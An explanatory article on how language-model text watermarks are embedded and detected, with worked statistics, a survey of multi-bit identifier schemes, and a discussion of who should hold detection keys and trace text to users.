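# Who can verify a language-model watermark: detection keys, access to the model, and trust in the provider

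## How a text watermark is inserted and tested for

A text watermark is a slight statistical pattern in which words a language model chooses when several would work equally well. The provider, meaning the company that runs the model, inserts the pattern while the model generates text, and a detector can later test a passage for it. The watermark adds no label or hidden characters to the text, and readers do not notice it. Only someone who has a secret number, called the detection key, can detect the pattern.

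Google has marked the text of its Gemini assistant in this way since 2024. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that every Claude model it released after 2 August would carry a mark too. On that day, the European Union's AI Act began to require providers to make generated content detectable by machines. The marks known to be in public use indicate only that a particular provider's model was probably involved in writing a passage. Researchers have also designed marks that carry a user's account number, and some users who objected to Claude's watermark believed that it did the same.

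### Tokens and the random draw

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 entries or more. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Raschka's teaching slides, *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the example text "The weather today is cold and" continues with "grey" with a probability of 0.50, "overcast" with 0.30, "gloomy" with 0.15 and "cloudy" with 0.05. Few readers care which of these four words appears, so a watermark can influence the choice.

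A language model ordinarily draws each token using a random number that nobody records. Watermarking replaces that number with one that can be computed again later. The provider feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which scrambles them into a number with no visible pattern. The same key and tokens always give the same number, but nobody without the key can tell these numbers from truly random ones, so they are called pseudorandom. The experiments in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text scheme, hash the key with the last four tokens.

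Those preceding tokens are in the text itself, so a detector with the key can recompute the number at each position and measure whether the tokens agree with the numbers more often than expected by chance. This text-only detection does not require running the model, and most published schemes allow it.

### Two families of watermark

The older published design biases the model's probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the pseudorandom number to split the vocabulary at every step into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of each green token before the scores become probabilities. With lists of equal size and δ = 2, green tokens that would together have held 50 percent of the probability end up with 88 percent. The constant has little effect where one token is nearly certain. If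 "Obama" has a 99 percent chance of following "Barack" and is red, it still appears about 93 percent of the time, even if every alternative is green. The method alters the model's output a little, and researchers can measure the loss in text quality.

The other family leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the original scheme while working at OpenAI and described it in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He later called it the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The software gives each candidate token a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) states this rule and presents a watermark from Meta built on the same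 idea.

Suppose the key yields 0.40 for "grey", 0.80 for "overcast", 0.70 for "gloomy" and 0.90 for "cloudy". The four results are 0.16, 0.48, 0.09 and 0.12, so "overcast" wins. "Cloudy" has the highest number but loses because its probability is low. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" wins exactly 30 percent of the time, as it would without a watermark. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities. It looks up the number for the word that appears, 0.80, and adds −ln(1 − 0.80), or 1.61, to a running total. This total averages 1 per token for unmarked text and more for marked text.

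This rule always produces the same answer for a given key and prompt. SynthID-Text avoids this by keeping some real randomness in the choice of each token. It samples a batch of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It then gives each candidate a pseudorandom 0 or 1, pairs the candidates, and keeps the one with the higher value in each pair, breaking ties at random. The remaining candidates get new values and are paired again until one token is left. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 such rounds, and they proved that comparing two candidates at a time leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Their detector averages the 0s and 1s assigned to the tokens in a passage. The result is near 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text.

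Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but anyone who knows pi can work out from the list of moves where they came from. OpenAI's newer scheme, textGrain, borrows from both families. It sorts the vocabulary into blocks, much as green lists do, but preserves the average probabilities. The drawback is that heavy human editing can hide it in cases where the Gumbel scheme would still be detectable, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*.

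### A worked test

Green lists make the easiest arithmetic. Take a passage of 200 tokens and a key that makes half of the vocabulary green at each step. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on green about half the time, so the expected count is 100. The detector recomputes the lists and finds 125. To judge whether 25 extra green tokens are a lot, Kirchenbauer and colleagues divide the surplus by the amount that such counts usually vary by chance:

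z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (125 − 100) / √50 ≈ 3.54

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the passage, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. A z of 3.54 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002.

The p-value means that if people wrote 10,000 passages of this length without using the key, about two would reach 125 green tokens by chance. It is not the probability that a person wrote this particular passage, and it does not make the model's involvement 99.98 percent certain. That probability also depends on how common marked text is among the passages tested. If a platform tests a million passages and only 100 carry the mark, then even a detector that catches all 100 will also flag around 200 unmarked passages at the same threshold, and two out of three accusations will be false. If half of the passages carried the mark, almost every accusation would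 be right, although the p-value would be the same.

The test also assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article about him can accumulate many green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise counting a repeated phrase only once.

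A detector needs a threshold to decide whether a text is marked. The threshold sets the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked. A stricter threshold lowers this rate, but it also lowers the detection rate, the share of marked texts correctly reported. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported a mark only when z exceeded 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A 200-token passage needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed that threshold, so the passage with 125 would not be reported as marked, despite its small p-value.

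A detection rate is almost meaningless without a false positive rate and a passage length. Using the z > 4 rule, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent of watermarked 200-token passages from a small 2022-era model. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source SynthID-Text on two more recent models and detected only 39 percent at that length, even though they allowed a much higher false positive rate of 1 percent. Part of the gap is probably because SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Part may also come from the models, since more advanced ones tend to have fewer plausible choices for each token.

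### Short, factual and edited text

Longer passages give stronger evidence because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root. With the same 62.5 percent green share as in the example, a 40-token passage gives a z of 1.58 and a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence of a watermark. An 800-token passage gives a z of 7.07. Aaronson said his own prototype needed a few hundred tokens.

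Factual text is hard to watermark for a different reason. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the key cannot affect the choice. Entropy measures how much choice there is at each step, and is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. For the Gumbel scheme, Sander and colleagues show that the expected score of a marked passage exceeds that of an unmarked one by at least 0.64 times the passage's entropy. Computer code often has little entropy and comes in short pieces, and Nemecek and colleagues found detection on code barely better than chance.

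Editing a watermarked text removes evidence of the watermark. A replacement token was not chosen using the key, and it also changes the hash for the tokens after it. If the hash uses the previous four tokens, one replacement removes the evidence at its own position and the next four. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), published with the scheme's release in the company's software library, describes the number of tokens used as a compromise, because using more makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to remove by editing.

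Light editing usually leaves enough of the watermark to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a passage of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. This turns 400 positions red, and the z-score is still 6.3. But thorough paraphrase or translation by another system generally removes the watermark.

When Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, only the corrections can contain the watermark, and there are probably too few of them for a test to detect it. If Claude edits the essay more heavily, the test may well detect the watermark. A positive result therefore cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, as Anthropic acknowledges. A negative result also does not show that a person wrote the text, because the text may be short or reworded, or may come from another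 company's model with a different key.

### Marks that carry a message

All of these tests check only whether the mark is present. A mark that carries no further message is called zero-bit. A multi-bit mark also carries a message, such as a user number, a model version or a date. The message can determine which part of the vocabulary the watermark favours at each step, so that the detector can recover the message by working out which parts were favoured. Recovering the message is called extraction, and the recovered message is called an identifier.

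The parts of a watermark's message have to share the limited evidence in the text. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) puts 24 bits into 300 tokens, enough for about 16.8 million different user numbers. It splits the message into 12 symbols, leaving an average of 25 tokens for each. Its detector uses the model's own probabilities, but the scheme in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) recovers its message without them and can also serve as a zero-bit mark.

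Watermarks that carry a user identifier remain mainly research proposals, and European law does not require them. The AI Act's marking rule concerns only whether a text is AI-generated, and Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, places longer messages outside its scope. SynthID-Text as published is zero-bit, meaning that it marks a text without encoding a message, and Anthropic states that neither Claude's watermark nor its key holds anything about a user. However, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, a provider could trace a text without an embedded message by giving each customer a separate key and trying the keys one after another. No outside test could distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key.

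### Four roles in one question

Suppose a teacher wants to know who can verify the watermark in an essay. This question combines four separate jobs. The provider, which controls the sampling, inserts the mark. Detecting it requires the key, or permission to use a detector that the key's holder runs. If the mark carries an identifier, somebody has to use the provider's private records to match it to an account or a person, a step called resolution. Finally, the teacher, an examination board or perhaps a court relies on the result, and none of them may have seen the key or the records.

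One company can insert a watermark, detect it and resolve any identifier it carries, but the statistics do not require the same company to do all three. Anyone with the key and the 200 tokens would count the same 125 green ones. Providers keep the key secret for reasons unrelated to this calculation. As their makers describe them, the watermarks in Gemini and Claude carry no identifier, so the practical dispute is about who may run the detector and why anyone else should accept its result.

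## Why tracing text to a user may need the provider

If a court learns that an anonymous letter carries the user number 4,211,907, it still does not know who wrote the letter. Only the company that issued the number can say whose account it is. From this, Zhu and colleagues, who designed the QuantileMark scheme, argue that tracing text with a multi-bit watermark is inherently the provider's job, and that the provider must therefore run the detector too. They give the argument only a few sentences, but if it is right, no outside verifier needs to be able to read such a watermark. Put in order, it goes like this:

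1. A multi-bit watermark carries an identifier, such as a user number.
2. An outsider who extracts the identifier cannot match it to a person without the provider's private user database.
3. So the provider is the root of trust for identity: everyone else depends on its word, and nobody checks it.
4. So the company that hosts the model must also control detection.
5. So the detector may use the model's own probabilities, which the host always has.

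The conclusion matters to Zhu and colleagues because QuantileMark's detector needs those probabilities, which help it recover more of the message. In one of their tests, it recovered 95 percent of the bits correctly, compared with 88 percent for MPAC, an older scheme that needs only the text and the key.

### Which identifiers need private records

The message in a multi-bit watermark need not be a user number, and some messages can be interpreted without the provider's private records. A date needs no database, and anyone can look up a model version in a published list. A provider could also give each business customer a code and publish the codes, much as governments publish company registration numbers.

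The identifier can also name the provider. *CredID* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which a trusted third party gives each AI company a secret identifier and keeps the list. Extracting the identifier from a text shows which company's model produced it, without using a user database.

The claim is mostly right for user numbers, with some complications. One is that the numbers may be too short to give every user a different one. ChatGPT had about 800 million users in October 2025, so about 48 of them would have had to share each of QuantileMark's 16.8 million numbers. Giving each user a separate number would take 30 bits.

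Another complication is that the company running the model may not be the one that knows the user. *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to insert a watermark without changing the model's probabilities. The software requests several versions of each sentence from the model and keeps the one whose score on a certain measure is closest to a target computed from the key. A homework-help company that rents its model from a large laboratory could watermark its students' text this way. The company would hold the students' records, and the laboratory might see only one business customer.

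A watermark can also outlast the provider's records, since it remains as long as the text does. OpenAI (2025) warns in its policy on government data requests that it may not retain records unless an agency asks it to preserve them. It then preserves them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. A number extracted from an old text might therefore no longer identify a user, no matter who extracts it.

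### Reading a number without knowing the name

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that the provider must control detection because only the provider can name the user. A witness to a hit-and-run can read the car's number plate and leave the licensing authority to match it to an owner. Reading a watermark, unlike reading a number plate, requires a secret key, but the provider could share that key and keep the user database to itself.

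Several schemes already let a detector read the hidden message without running the model or looking up an account. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the message into pairs of bits. At each token, the software uses a key and the two preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary, then cuts it into four equal parts, one for each possible pair. To write a pair, it leaves out the matching part and favours the other three. It does this with several keys at once and favours only the tokens that no key leaves out. The detector repeats the shuffles and counts how many tokens of the text fall into each part. The part with the fewest tokens indicates the pair of bits. The detector needs only the text, the keys and the vocabulary.

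An outsider who cannot run the model may need a longer text. When Xu and colleagues tested MPAC with a 16-bit message, it got 95 percent of the bits right from 500 tokens but only 84 percent from 100. They designed XMark partly to do better on short texts. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to use the model's probabilities, but it has nothing to do with who keeps the user records. A provider that chooses a detector that needs the model creates the dependence that the argument was meant to justify. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that QuantileMark in its current form rules out public verification from text alone.

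### Whoever wants a name must ask anyway

The best argument for provider-run detection is that anyone who wants to identify the user who generated a text has to go to the provider anyway, usually with a court order. If the provider can check for the watermark while handling that request, an outside detector saves little effort.

Zhu and colleagues add that their design protects privacy because the embedded number is "meaningless to third parties", but that is true only while third parties cannot extract it. If anyone could read the numbers, and the same one appeared in an anonymous blog and a job applicant's signed cover letter, a reader could identify the blogger without asking the provider. This is a better argument for restricting extraction than the one they give. A provider could avoid the problem by using a fresh number for every response, but it would need far more numbers and a record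 of which account received each one. ChatGPT was getting about two billion visits a month in 2023, and numbering one month of those visits would take 31 bits.

The practical defence is limited, though, because providers do not accept every request. OpenAI requires government requests to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the account. In *Civil user data requests*, it asks private litigants for similar information, such as an email address, and warns that a name or an IP address alone may not be enough. A person defamed in an anonymous text does not have the author's account details or email address to put in the request. If an outsider could extract a user number, the victim could make a specific request to a court.

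Other people don't need the user's name. A review site may want to know whether forty glowing reviews of one restaurant came from the same account, which only requires checking whether the numbers in their watermarks match. A user whom the provider has accused of misuse may want someone else to repeat the watermark reading. Having to go through the provider is a serious drawback for both, because they want an independent answer.

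### Three divisions of labour

Suppose a newspaper receives an anonymous threatening letter, and the model that wrote it puts user numbers in its text.

**The provider does everything.** The newspaper or, more likely, the police send the letter to the provider, which finds the watermark, reads the number and looks up the account. The provider learns what the letter says, who is asking and who the user is, while the police learn only what the provider tells them. The user may also find out. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to notify users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional.

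In this arrangement, the provider can lie at every stage. It can report that there is no watermark, that the number is unreadable, or that the number belongs to someone else. If it reports no watermark, nobody will ask it for a name. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (Räz, 2024) considers why a provider might lie even about the simpler matter of whether its model wrote a text. The provider could claim that its model wrote the old dissertation of an official who wants to regulate it. It could also charge more for text that is unmarked, or marked with a second key that the public detector does not check. Räz admits that the dissertation example is a bit contrived. The provider probably has no reason to lie about an ordinary threatening letter.

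**An outsider extracts the number and the provider matches it to an account.** Räz proposes a clearing-house, independent of the AI companies, that either receives their keys or issues keys to them. Its intended job is to check whether a model wrote a text, but it could also read user numbers. The clearing-house would learn the number in the letter and could check whether other texts sent to it contained the same number. The provider would learn which account was under suspicion but would not need to see the letter.

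Once the clearing-house has recorded the number, the provider can no longer deny that the letter is marked. The provider can still name the wrong account or say it has deleted its own record. But if the same number appears in another case, the provider will have to name the same account or explain why it can't. The clearing-house cannot detect a provider that put the wrong number into the text or didn't watermark it.

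The outsider could also lie, reporting a number that is not in the letter in order to unmask somebody else. The provider could catch this by asking for the letter and repeating the extraction, but then it would see the letter after all. In most schemes, anyone who can read the watermark can also write it, so a dishonest outsider could produce text carrying an innocent user's number.

In CredID, providers can still influence the result even though a third party decides it. The third party sends the disputed text to the AI companies with a table of seeds, the numbers from which their watermarks start. Each company reports how well the text matches each seed, and the third party picks the best match, by a vote if necessary. The third party never sees users' prompts, which is good for privacy. But a company that wants to disown a text can report a poor match, and it is unclear how companies with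 different watermarks would outvote it. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) also calls for a trusted third party, so that providers cannot misreport results, but one that works without the secret key.

**An outsider extracts the number and someone other than the provider matches it to an account.** The provider could deposit its table of numbers and accounts with an escrow agent, an independent party that opens an entry only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The clearing-house would read the number and the agent would look up the account, so the provider need not learn of the request.

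The provider could still deposit a false table, but it would have to do so before knowing which text would end up in dispute. That makes it much harder to protect a particular customer or frame a particular critic. Escrow also requires trusting the agent, which could name the wrong person or leak a list of everyone who uses the service. The agent would need a new entry for every new account. If the clearing-house and the agent colluded, they could identify anyone whose text they had.

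A court could also order the provider to produce only the relevant entry, without a standing escrow. This avoids a second copy of the user list, but the provider then knows whom it is being asked about before it answers. Its honesty depends on the penalty for misleading a court, which is probably enough for most crimes. Escrow would be justified mainly where the provider has a stake in the answer, for instance when the suspect is an employee or an important customer. Escrow remains hypothetical, because no major provider is known to put user numbers in its text.

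### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A provider can also recognise its own text without a watermark, by storing everything its model writes and searching the stored text. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), because rewording a text removes much of its watermark but little of its meaning. The provider indexes each output by its words, as a search engine would, or converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone submits a text, the software finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

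They tested the idea on 300-token answers from GPT2-XL, an early model, after a second model had heavily reworded them. A green-list detector caught 56 percent of these, while a search of 3,000 stored outputs caught 98 percent, both at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In a larger test with 15 million stored outputs, the search caught 97 percent of reworded passages based on Project Gutenberg books and 80 percent of those based on Wikipedia, down from 90 percent for Wikipedia with one million stored outputs. It caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token texts.

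Storing a provider's outputs is feasible. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill about 5 terabytes a month, roughly one portable hard disk. The accuracy of a search at that scale is harder to judge, because ChatGPT's monthly visits were over 130 times the number of outputs in their largest test. They point out that probably only a provider could run an experiment with a billion outputs. Repeated rewording can also make search less accurate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five rounds of rewording cut detection accuracy by 75 percent, although some of the texts may no longer have meant the same thing.

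If the provider stores each output with the user's account, one search finds both the text and the user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a similar case, an investigation into the administrator of several child-abuse websites. The suspect told an undercover agent about specific prompts he had given ChatGPT and the responses he got. A US court then issued a warrant for the data of whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet. How OpenAI found the account is not public. Investigators more often start with a suspect. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) describes an FBI warrant to xAI for the prompts of a person whom agents had already identified, so a watermark would not have helped them find anyone.

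Searching stored outputs depends on the provider even more than a watermark does, because only the provider has the store. It can delete entries or, more seriously, add them later. If a provider falsely claims that an old dissertation carries its watermark, a court that obtains the key can rerun the test and find no watermark. If the provider instead adds the dissertation to its stored outputs, the search will find it, and the court has to decide whether the records are genuine.

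Users can tamper with the store as well. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, note that a user can ask a model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, which then becomes one of the model's stored outputs. A student could do the same with a classmate's essay, then report the classmate for cheating. Song and Shahabi suggest ignoring any output that was very likely given the prompt, which the provider can check because it has the prompt and the model. A watermark largely avoids the problem because a model that is copying text has almost no choice of words, so its output contains almost no trace of the key. Famous passages that a model has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, cause false matches even when nobody intends harm. Krishna and colleagues suggest catching these by searching the training data too.

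The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A provider that embeds user numbers has to keep a table of accounts, while one that searches outputs has to keep everything its users have received. Krishna and colleagues argued that detection could justify overriding a user's request for deletion under European data protection law. Song and Shahabi treat the same law, along with the risk of leaks, as a reason not to keep such a store. They add that some services, including ChatGPT Enterprise, offer customers zero data retention, so a search would miss anything written there. Pfefferkorn thinks the ChatGPT warrant was properly limited to one user but expects broader ones to follow, as happened when US police began asking Google to identify everyone who had searched for a given phrase. Google received so many requests for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. If an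 AI company likewise stopped storing conversations, it could not search them to trace a text.

An outsider can build a smaller store of generated texts. *SEFD* (2024) describes a detector for places where texts arrive one after another, such as a discussion site. When the detector classifies a text as model-written and finds nothing similar in its store, it adds the text so that it can recognise reworded versions later. This requires nothing from the provider, but it works only if the original reaches the site before the paraphrase. If the detector wrongly flags a person's post, it may then flag similar posts by other people. Even a correct match does not identify the account that generated the text.

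## What black-box verification means, and what it can do

Researchers call a check "black-box" when some part of the system is hidden from the person making it. In different papers, the hidden part may be the model, the secret key or the provider's detector. What the person can find out depends on which part is hidden.

### Three meanings of the term

In most research on multi-bit watermarks, "black-box" means that the verifier works without the model. The verifier does text-only detection, using the text and the key to test whether that particular text is watermarked and, if the mark is multi-bit, to recover the message.

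Other researchers test for a watermark using only query access to a model, without a key or a disputed text. They send the model prompts, as any customer can, and look for patterns in the replies that would reveal a watermark. A regulator could use such a test to check whether a company marks its output as it says it does.

Black-box verification can also mean sending a text to the provider's own detector and getting back an answer, perhaps only "marked" or "not marked". The provider keeps the key, runs the calculation, and decides who may use the detector. A few researchers use "black-box" for the more ambitious task of testing a given text without the provider's secret key.

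The table shows what each person has. The weights are the numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model and see its probabilities.

| Who is checking | Disputed text | Key | Queries to the model | Weights | Question this person can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader | Yes | No | No | No | None about the watermark |
| Outsider with the key | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Does this text carry the mark, and what message? |
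| Customer testing the model | Not needed | No | Yes | No | Does this model watermark its output? |
| User of the provider's detector | Yes | No | No, only to the detector | No | What does the provider report about this text? |
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of these, often from a shorter text |

A teacher who has a student's essay and can query the model still cannot test the essay for the watermark. To do so, the teacher would have to reconstruct much of the key's pattern from the model's replies, which forgers try to do using tens of thousands of replies.

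### Reading a user number without the model

Many text-only schemes build on MPAC, which Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, designed to work "without any model access". Suppose a provider wants to put a 24-bit user number into a reply. It cuts the number into 12 pairs of bits, each of which is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The software then does the following at every token:

1. It hashes the key with the preceding tokens to get a pseudorandom number.
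2. It uses that number to pick one of the 12 positions in the message.
3. It uses the same number to shuffle the vocabulary and cut it into four equal lists, one for each possible pair.
4. It looks up the pair at the chosen position and raises the scores of all the tokens in the matching list.

The detector repeats the first three steps, which require only the key and the text. For each token, it records the position and the list that the token falls into. At the end, the list with the most tokens at each position gives the pair of bits written there.

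In a text of 300 tokens, each of the 12 positions gets 25 tokens on average. In unmarked text, each of a position's four lists should hold about a quarter of these, or 6.25, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.2. Suppose the list for "10" holds 13 of the 25 tokens at one position. That is about 3.1 standard deviations above the count expected by chance. It is also more than half of the tokens, so no other list can hold more, and the detector decodes the position as "10".

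One list with 13 or more tokens is still weak evidence that the text is marked. A given list gets that many by chance about 0.3 percent of the time, but there are 48 lists, so about 15 percent of unmarked texts would have at least one such list. The detector therefore has to combine evidence from all the positions. Yoo and colleagues add up the tokens in the 12 winning lists and compare the total with a quarter of the text, or 75 tokens.

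That comparison overstates the evidence for a watermark, because the detector has already picked the fullest list at each position. Even in unmarked text, the fullest of four lists holds about 9 of 25 tokens, so the total is around 106, which is four standard deviations above 75. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that, in a check on 1,000 human-written passages, the p-values suggested for MPAC and a later scheme, StealthInk, were unreliable. The remedy is to compare the total with simulated scores for unmarked text.

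The same effect makes longer messages harder to detect, because the winning lists in unmarked text hold more tokens as the message grows, and a marked text has to exceed that higher count. An 8-bit message has only four positions, and the winning lists in an unmarked 300-token text would hold about 93 tokens instead of 106. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Yoo and colleagues detected 98 percent of texts whose mark carried no message and 91 percent of those with a 32-bit message.

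When some positions are uncertain, the detector can list several possible messages instead of one. With 32-bit messages, the best of 16 candidates had 95 percent of its bits right. Yoo and colleagues suggest using such a list when an investigator can check a few possible times or leaks by other means.

### Leaving the model's probabilities intact

MPAC favours only a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. Xu and colleagues point out that this distorts the model's choices more than favouring a larger share would. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, or how surprising a text is to another language model. Lower perplexity generally means more fluent text. In *StealthInk*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured a median perplexity of 8.0 for unmarked text and 10.2 for text in which MPAC had embedded 24 bits.

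StealthInk avoids the distortion by making each change in one direction as likely as the opposite change. The software shuffles the vocabulary and lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. To write a 0 in the watermark, it calls the first half of the shuffled tokens red. It removes the probability from the stretch of line the red tokens cover and doubles the probability on the mirror-image stretch at the other end. Where the two stretches overlap, the probability stays the same.

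Take the four words that could continue "The weather today is cold and", and suppose that the shuffle gives the order overcast, cloudy, gloomy, grey. The red words are "overcast" and "cloudy", which cover the line from 0 to 0.35. The software sets them to zero and doubles the stretch from 0.65 to 1, which lies entirely within "grey". If the shuffle had given the reverse order, "grey" would have lost probability instead:

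| Word | Model's probability | After the first shuffle | After the reverse shuffle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Every order is as likely as its reverse, so the average probabilities do not change. The detector repeats the shuffles, counts how many tokens would be red for each possible value of a bit, and chooses the value with the fewest.

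This works only if the shuffles behave like fresh random ones. The software therefore leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the reply. A user could also look for a pattern by sending the same prompt thousands of times, so Jiang and colleagues put the seconds or milliseconds of a time stamp into the first tokens to keep the message changing.

In exchange, StealthInk provides weaker evidence. With 24 bits in 300 tokens, as in the worked example, its detector got 92 percent of the bits right, compared with 96 percent for MPAC. With 200 tokens, the figures were 87 and 94 percent.

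*MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) changes the random numbers and leaves the probabilities alone. One version builds on the Gumbel scheme, in which the key gives each candidate token a number between 0 and 1. To encode a 1, MirrorMark uses these numbers unchanged, and to encode a 0, it replaces each number R with 1 − R. The mirrored numbers are just as evenly spread, so the average probabilities stay the same.

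In the earlier Gumbel example, the key assigned 0.40 to "grey" and 0.80 to "overcast", and "overcast" won. If the bit is 0, mirroring changes these numbers to 0.60 and 0.20, and "grey" wins. A detector that finds "overcast" in the text scores it as −ln(1 − 0.80), or 1.61, for a bit of 1, and as −ln(1 − 0.20), or 0.22, for a bit of 0. The word is therefore evidence for one value and against the other, whereas with a separate key for each value it would provide no evidence about the wrong one.

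MirrorMark also distributes the tokens more evenly across positions. In the MPAC example, positions get 25 tokens on average, but one might get 16 by chance. MirrorMark gives each token to one of the positions that have had the fewest so far, and restarts the count at points that depend on the text. If someone adds or deletes a word, the detector's count is wrong only until the next restart.

### Writing every bit into every token

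*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* introduced the binomial scheme in May 2026. The scheme does not use positions. For a 32-bit message, the key gives every token in the vocabulary 32 coin flips at each step, one per bit. A typical token's flips agree with about 16 bits of the message, and the software favours tokens that agree with more. To read a bit, the detector looks up the corresponding flip for every token in the text and takes the majority value.

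A 300-token text therefore provides 300 weak votes on each bit. MPAC would divide the same text among 16 positions, giving about 19 stronger votes on each pair of bits. The detector can also report a confidence level for each bit. In unmarked text, the votes split about evenly, and 173 or more of the 300 fall on the same side less than 1 percent of the time.

A multi-bit detector returns a message from any text, even one that contains none. Most earlier studies tested only marked texts and reported the share of bits recovered correctly. In tests of the binomial scheme, a bit counted as correct only if it matched the embedded message and its majority would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This threshold applies to each bit separately, so with 32 bits, about a quarter of unmarked texts would have at least one bit that passed. A verifier should therefore first test whether the text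 as a whole is marked.

In an optional version, the software tracks which bits are behind and favours tokens that help them. More messages then come out entirely right, but fewer individual bits pass the 1 percent test, because the software stops strengthening a bit once it is safely ahead.

### How accurate the readings are

*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends SynthID-Text's tournament to carry a message. Each bit determines whether high or low values win, and each token can carry two bits. The detector takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per text. The table compares this scheme with the other text-only schemes. Random guessing would get 50 percent of the message bits right.

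| Scheme | Tested by | Bits | Tokens | Bits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAC | Jiang and colleagues, for StealthInk | 24 | 300 | 96% |
| StealthInk | The same | 24 | 300 | 92% |
| MirrorMark, Gumbel version | Jiang and colleagues, for MirrorMark | 36 | 300 | 98% |
| WorldCup | Wang and colleagues | 32 | up to 256 | 96% on Llama 3, 91% on Gemma 2 |
| Binomial, SynthID version | *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* | 32 | 250–350 | 79% |
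| MirrorMark, Gumbel version | The same | 32 | 250–350 | 70% |
| StealthInk | The same | 32 | 250–350 | 68% |

MirrorMark's two results probably differ mainly because the text was more varied in one test than in the other. The lower result also comes from a reimplementation, because there was no official code. MirrorMark used an older model at a temperature of 1, while the later test used a newer one at 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a lower temperature leaves less choice for a watermark to influence. Raising the temperature to 1 in the later test increased the share of MirrorMark's bits that were correct and passed the 1 percent test from 3 to 72 percent. Accuracy figures from highly varied text may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy for an assistant that chooses its words more predictably.

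The recovered user number can also be wrong even when most of its bits are right. If errors were independent, a detector that gets 96 percent of bits right would recover all 24 bits only about 40 percent of the time, and one that gets 92 percent right would do so about 13 percent of the time. The SynthID version of the binomial scheme recovered the whole 32-bit message from only 0.3 percent of texts. Versions that may alter the model's probabilities do better. At a temperature of 1, one of them recovered 63 percent of messages in full, with a modest rise in perplexity.

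A provider can add redundant bits that let the detector correct errors, but this may make the text worse. In the StealthInk tests, RSBH, a scheme that does this, recovered 99.9 percent of the bits in 24-bit messages from just 200 tokens. The median perplexity of its text was 42.6, more than five times that of unmarked text.

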